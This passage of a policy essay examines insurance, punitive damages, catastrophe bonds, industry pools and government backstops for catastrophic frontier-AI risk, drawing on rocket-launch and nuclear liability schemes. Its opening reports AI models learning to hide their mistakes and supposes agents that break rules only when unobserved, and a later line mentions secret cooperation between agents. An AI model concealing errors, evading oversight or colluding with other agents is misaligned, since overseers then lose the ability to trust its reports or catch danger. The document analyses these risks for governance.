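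Premiums based on claims may also fail to reflect the risk of disaster if models learn to conceal what they do. Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had learned to hide their mistakes. Suppose a developer trains its agents until it sees no more small violations. The agents may have become safer, or they may have learned to break rules only when nobody can catch them. Claims and premiums would fall in both cases, but in the second the chance of a disaster would be as high as before, with fewer warnings.

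An insurer could partly guard against this by paying for honesty tests and rewarding developers that let outsiders read their agents' records. But it would need a motive other than reducing its own claims, which is partly why Weil would keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

### Making near misses expensive

Weil's other remedy is the punitive damages for near misses described earlier.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections to punitive damages on this scale. They might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link between the accidents and the danger case by case, with inconsistent results. Developers would get such a noisy signal that they might prefer to spend the money on better lawyers.

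The constitutional objection is serious. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would satisfy due process. In the earlier example, a court would have added $900 million to the damages for each small accident, which is 90 times the loss for an accident that did $10 million of damage. The Court does let judges also consider potential harm, which helps Weil's case. But it has focused on harm to the person suing, and most of the people a catastrophe might have killed would not be plaintiffs.

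The Pareto example shows how hard the sum would be to estimate. To make the startup with $500 million pay for the harm above that amount, a court would have to add an average of $200,000 to the damages for each accident if the exponent is 2, and $68 million if it is 1.1. Juries would have to choose between those figures based on very few accidents.

Some near misses also leave nobody with a significant loss to sue over. The volunteer who turned down a Mythos 5 agent's harmful code in the British institute's test lost little besides time, although the attempt may have come closer to disaster than some accidents that cost money. A regulator could impose a penalty even if nobody was harmed, but it would face the same problem of choosing the amount.

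Awarding damages for near misses could also discourage developers from reporting them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalizing laboratories for prompt reports makes everyone less safe in the long run, and they suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident. Courts could similarly reserve the largest awards for developers that concealed a near miss or ignored earlier ones. Careless developers that reported promptly would then pay less than the full cost of the risk they created, but other developers could learn from their accidents.

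### When no court could act

Damages, insurance and bonds for accidents all depend on courts and banks still working afterwards. Weil notes that some AI catastrophes might leave the legal system unable to function. Trout adds that even governments are judgment-proof against an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A larger posted sum would not help the victims of such a disaster, because nobody could pay it out.

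Money can influence a developer's decisions about catastrophic risk only if the developer can lose it before a catastrophe occurs. A charge on each dangerous test would meet that condition, as would a bond that the regulator could collect for concealed results before anyone was hurt.

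## Dividing a catastrophic loss into layers

A rocket crash or a reactor accident could damage a city, and no company could buy enough insurance to cover either. US law splits these losses into layers. A private insurer pays the first part. The government may pay the next part after a rocket crash, and the other nuclear operators pay it after a reactor accident. Several proposals for frontier AI copy one or both of these arrangements.

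### Rocket launches

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It must also prove that it can pay for harm to outsiders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* sets out the process:

1. The company sends the FAA details of the planned flight.
2. Within 90 days, the FAA works out the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss that still has at least a stated small chance of happening. The threshold is one in ten million for harm to outsiders, and one in 100,000 for damage to government property and harm to government staff at the launch site.
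3. The company buys insurance for those amounts, up to a cap. The cap is $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property. If the world market offers less than that at a reasonable cost, the lower amount applies.

The estimates below are for an imaginary launch.

| Loss to outsiders of at least | Chance per launch |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $90 million | 1 in 1 million |
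| $260 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The maximum probable loss is $260 million, so the company insures for that much. It doesn't have to insure against the $2 billion loss because the chance of that loss is below the threshold. If the loss with a one-in-ten-million chance had been $700 million, the company would have bought only $500 million of cover.

The government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion today), under the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*. A company that caused the harm through willful misconduct gets nothing. The launch company is responsible again for claims above the government's limit.

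Victims can't count on the government's money. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* commits the government to pay only "to the extent provided in advance in an appropriation law" or in later legislation. The FAA would have to write a compensation plan, the president would submit it, and Congress would have to approve it. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018), a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, concluded that policy and politics would decide whether the government pays. No launch accident has yet tested this.

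The arrangement is temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the annual defense bill would move the expiry date from September 2025 to September 2028, and Congress passed the extension.

The FAA's rules for launch insurance policies would be worth copying for AI. The insurer must pay victims even if the launch company broke the policy's conditions or stopped paying premiums. With a similar rule for AI, victims would still be paid if a developer had lied on its application. The policy must also list every exclusion, and a company can have a deductible only if it keeps that amount in escrow or can show that the money is free for claims.

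The maximum probable loss is harder to copy. In the earlier example, a startup expects one accident every ten years, and each accident does at least $10 million of damage. If a regulator treated a year of the startup's tests as one launch and used the FAA's one-in-ten-million threshold, the required amount would depend almost entirely on the tail exponent, which nobody knows.

| Tail exponent | Maximum probable loss |
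|---|---|
| 2 | $10 billion |
| 1.5 | $100 billion |
| 1.1 | $2.8 trillion |

The FAA can do better because a rocket carries a known amount of fuel along a planned route over places with known populations. Even so, *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office has at times found the FAA's method outdated. An AI regulator that copied the formula would nearly always apply the cap, and might as well set a flat amount.

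### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for accidents at American nuclear plants. In the first layer, the operator of a large plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site.

If claims exceed that, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident. Each operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs short, for a total of about $166 million. Payments are capped at about $25 million per reactor in any year. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to nearly $16 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last raised the premium for inflation in 2023. Trout and colleagues put the layer at about $13 billion, apparently an older figure.

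The two layers together, about $16.3 billion, are also the legal limit on what the industry owes for one accident. If damages exceed that limit, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but it hasn't committed to any amount. The 1957 law gave operators a $500 million federal guarantee on top of $60 million of private insurance, but retrospective premiums later replaced that guarantee for large reactors. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

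An accident that did $5 billion of damage would use up the site's $500 million policy. The operators would cover the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor, and could pay it over two years. They have never had to make these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer.

Retrospective premiums give operators a reason to care about each other's safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives an example of the institute's power. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief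 executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Companies that insure through the industry's own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must belong to the institute.

Nuclear operators had reasons to help each other besides the shared premium. They feared stricter regulation, and they knew that another meltdown would turn the public against every plant. Frontier AI developers already have some of the same worries, but they would have more to lose by helping each other than nuclear utilities did, because the utilities mostly sold power in separate territories.

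### The subsidy objection

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk above the liability limit. Japan's government has estimated the cost of compensation and off-site cleanup after the Fukushima accident at around $100 billion, about six times what the American scheme could pay.

The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 a year per reactor. Economists' estimates in the 1990s ranged from about $2 million to $22 million. The lower figures would hardly affect a plant's costs, but the highest would benefit its owner significantly.

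Trout defends a limit on liability by arguing that, in practice, liability is always limited to what the company owns. If the law sets the limit well above that and requires insurance, the company has a stronger incentive to take care. He also doubts that raising the limit beyond about $200 billion would make an AI developer more careful, and expects that it would only discourage AI development. That is plausible for a developer that a much smaller loss would bankrupt, but it doesn't help the victims of a larger accident.

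The government used to charge operators a fee for its guarantee, and according to Trout and colleagues it has made a modest profit from the whole scheme. But the fee was a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power, so, as Trout points out, the only precaution it could have encouraged was building a smaller plant.

Launch companies pay no fee for the government's promise to cover claims. Supporters of this arrangement answer that private cover is limited and that some foreign competitors have unlimited government backing. AI developers would surely make the same argument about foreign competition.

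Terrorism insurance is the clearest case of a subsidy. Before September 11, 2001, insurers mostly covered terrorism without charging for it. Afterwards they excluded it, and major construction projects stopped because owners could no longer get the cover their bank loans required. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

Under the current version of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. Once an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous year. The program does not cover losses above $100 billion a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the Treasury can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on customers. The 2019 renewal runs to the end of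 2027. Trout and colleagues call the program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made insured businesses less careful.

One part of the program would be useful without the subsidy. The government makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be cheap, and it would force insurers to think about disasters they might otherwise miss. But insurers could probably estimate the damage from a given scenario much better than its probability, and they need both to set a premium.

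### Private cover for AI catastrophes

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) follows the nuclear model most closely. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Using the pool for recurring losses is an odd choice. Retrospective premiums work for nuclear power because operators almost never have to pay them, but under this proposal careful developers would regularly pay for careless ones.

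Trout's mandate of about $2 billion or more for each leading developer concentrates on the private layer. Trout contrasts it with a broad mandate that would require many AI companies to carry around $100 million each and let insurers choose the exclusions. Insurers would compete to sell that cover but would exclude catastrophes. His mandate would name the dangers that insurers must cover, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure.

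At his rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The main objection, which he accepts, is that nobody would sell that much. If developers didn't form a mutual, regulators would make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association. He expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would, so the threat of it would give them a reason to form one.

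He acknowledges a drawback of having a single insurer for the whole industry. If courts judge developers by the industry's normal practice, the insurer can reduce claims by keeping that practice lax. Research showing how to contain agents better could make every customer that hadn't adopted the new method look negligent. Strict liability would remove this problem because the insurer would pay for accidents whatever the industry's standards were.

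Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue for a mutual. Because their own money would be at risk, developers would use it to enforce common standards, review each other's accidents and pay for safety research together. They also argue that courts are too slow, and that most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

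Trout, Dattani and Kvist work at the same AI insurance company. Their paper *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* takes as its model the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

The Philadelphia mutual had many members, so one house fire cost each of them little. An AI mutual might have only five members. If one had a $2 billion accident and the others split the bill, each would owe $500 million. A flaw common to all their models could also cause several accidents at once, and members might agree to be lenient with each other. A mutual could reduce these problems by buying reinsurance from an outside company, which would then have its own money at stake.

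### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes spreading the cost without an insurer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remaining damages. Friedman took the idea from state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, so a rival with a 20% share would owe $18 billion of the remaining $90 billion. A company facing that bill would want to know how its competitors run their tests, and might share its safety tools with them for free.

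One objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if others will cover its losses. Friedman would make the responsible company pay everything it can first, so it would be no better off than it is now. He would allow exceptions where a company's failure would itself be dangerous, for example if its technology might pass to a less scrupulous buyer. In such cases, its rivals' payments could be loans.

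A more serious problem is that the formula measures size better than care. A large developer with excellent containment could owe more than a small one with none. The large developer might also be unable to stop the small one, because Friedman's proposal gives companies a reason to watch each other but no right to inspect. If the bill were large enough, one developer's collapse might bankrupt others. The nuclear scheme avoids this by capping what each reactor's owner can owe.

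### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those insurers sell to cover hurricanes. Investors would receive interest from the developer every year and get their money back unless a catastrophe met the bond's conditions. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money.

They derive the price from the expected yearly loss, which they guess at 2% of the money invested. Buyers of catastrophe bonds also want a margin of several times the expected loss, and Reti and Weil assume four to six times because the risk is so unfamiliar:

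2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

They then assume that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The resulting $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the collateral could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required it.

That price is close to the cost of escrow, since by the earlier estimate a developer gives up about 11% a year on money it locks away. Unlike escrow, a bond puts investors' money at risk in an accident instead of the developer's.

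The interest rate could also reward safety. If outside assessors found that a developer had cut its expected loss from 2% to 1%, its rate would fall to between 5% and 7% at the same margins. On a $500 million bond, that would save the developer $25 million to $35 million a year, while the expected payout would fall by only $5 million. Reti and Weil propose measuring safety with an independent index, but it doesn't exist yet, and developers would work hard to influence it.

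Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers and brokers, object that investors know far less about a developer's models than the developer does. Someone would still have to inspect the company and estimate the risk before a bond could sell. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. A disaster that triggered AI bonds would also push down technology shares, so investors would lose money on both. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against those shares.

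A related proposal, AI risk bonds, would let each developer write its own trigger. Supporters argue that outsiders can't list every way a model might misbehave, and that investors would demand a higher return for a vague or weak definition. Investors would probably dislike a vague trigger, but a weak one that almost nothing could set off would suit them, because they lose money only when the bond pays out. A regulator that accepted these bonds as proof of cover would therefore have to approve the triggers.

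### Paying the government for cover

Trout has also proposed that the government insure the risks that nobody else can. A developer would have to join the program to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect an estimate of the risk, unlike the old nuclear fee.

The estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would pay them for answers that turned out to be more common than people expected, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The answer's score is

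ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 40% of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, but the typical prediction was that 25% would. That answer scores ln(1.6), or 0.47. If the other 60% said 0.1%, and the typical prediction was 75%, their answer scores ln(0.8), or −0.22. In theory, experts can expect to score best by answering honestly if most others do, because people tend to expect their own view to be more common than others think it is.

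Developers would have a strong reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate would cut their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But those answers would still affect its rivals' fees, so it could gain by exaggerating the danger. He would also survey mainly independent experts and fine anyone who colluded, and he accepts that the method needs more testing. Even honest experts could be wrong, as many were about the chance of secret cooperation between agents.

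Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favors projects several developers support. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, of which the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

This is the only one of these proposals that charges a developer for harm beyond what the private sector could ever pay, but it collects the fee at training. A developer that had paid would owe nothing extra for running a dangerous test with poor containment, so a regulator would need to charge a second fee for the test.

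### A tower for one test

These ideas can be combined. Suppose a large developer plans a hacking test with 1,000 agents and reduced safeguards. The law requires $100 billion of cover in four layers, and five large developers belong to the industry pool. The last two columns show the case where the test causes an accident. They use the loss distribution from the earlier example, which has a tail exponent of 1.1 and an average loss of $110 million.

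| Layer | Losses it pays | Who has a reason to watch | Chance that an accident reaches it | Share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own money | First $50 million | The developer's managers | Certain | 23% |
| Insurer | $50 million to $500 million | The insurer's engineers | 1 in 6 | 16% |
| Industry pool | $500 million to $10 billion | The other four developers | 1 in 74 | 16% |
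| State | $10 billion to $100 billion | Officials who approve the test | 1 in 2,000 | 9% |
| Nobody | Above $100 billion | Nobody with money in the tower | 1 in 25,000 | 36% |

The developer would keep its $50 million in escrow so that victims could receive fixed first payments within days. Losing that sum would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue, so most of the pressure on it would have to come from the people responsible for the other layers.

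At Trout's rates, the insurer would charge $27 million to $45 million a year for its $450 million layer. Its engineers would have good reason to check that the test had no internet connection, and the developer couldn't start without their approval. The engineers would have little reason to care whether losses from an accident grew past $500 million.

The other developers would start to pay at that point. Each of the pool's five members, including the one that caused the accident, would owe up to $1.9 billion. A $3 billion accident would cost each of them $500 million. The members understand the dangers better than any insurer. To keep rivals out of each other's records, the pool could employ its own inspectors under strict confidentiality, as nuclear operators do through their institute. The inspectors would have the power to report a reckless member to the regulator. The pool would also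 need a guarantee from each member, since an AI company might be unable to raise $1.9 billion just after a disaster had frightened its investors.

A catastrophe bond could cover the layer of losses between the insurer's and the pool's. With a $500 million bond, the other developers would pay nothing until losses reached $1 billion. Investors would study the developer before buying, but they would have little influence over it afterwards.

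The state's layer needs the most care, because if the government simply paid the $90 billion, a company as rich as Alphabet could leave taxpayers with a bill it could afford. The government should pay victims quickly and then recover as much as it can from the developer, following Friedman's rule that the responsible company pays first. It should also charge a fee for each test, and Congress should commit the money in advance, which it hasn't done for rocket launches.

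Officials monitoring a test wouldn't have their own money at stake, and they might be under pressure to help American companies stay ahead. But only they would have the legal power to stop a test, and they may know things that insurers don't. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much models could help with weapons or hacking.

The size of the uncovered part depends on the exponent. If it is 1.1, more than a third of the expected harm lies above $100 billion, even though only one accident in 25,000 exceeds that amount. If it is 2, harm above $100 billion contributes only $1,000 to the average loss of $20 million per accident, so the state's layer would cost almost nothing.

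The tower covers only test accidents. It wouldn't pay for a loss of any size caused by dangers that the test missed, or by an intrusion that nobody traced back to the developer. The regulator would still need a separate bond for honest testing.

A large accident would also use up the tower. The pool's members might spend years paying off their share, and the insurer might not offer another policy. The regulator would then have to either stop dangerous tests at all five companies until someone replaced the money, or let them go ahead with less cover just after learning how badly a test could go wrong.
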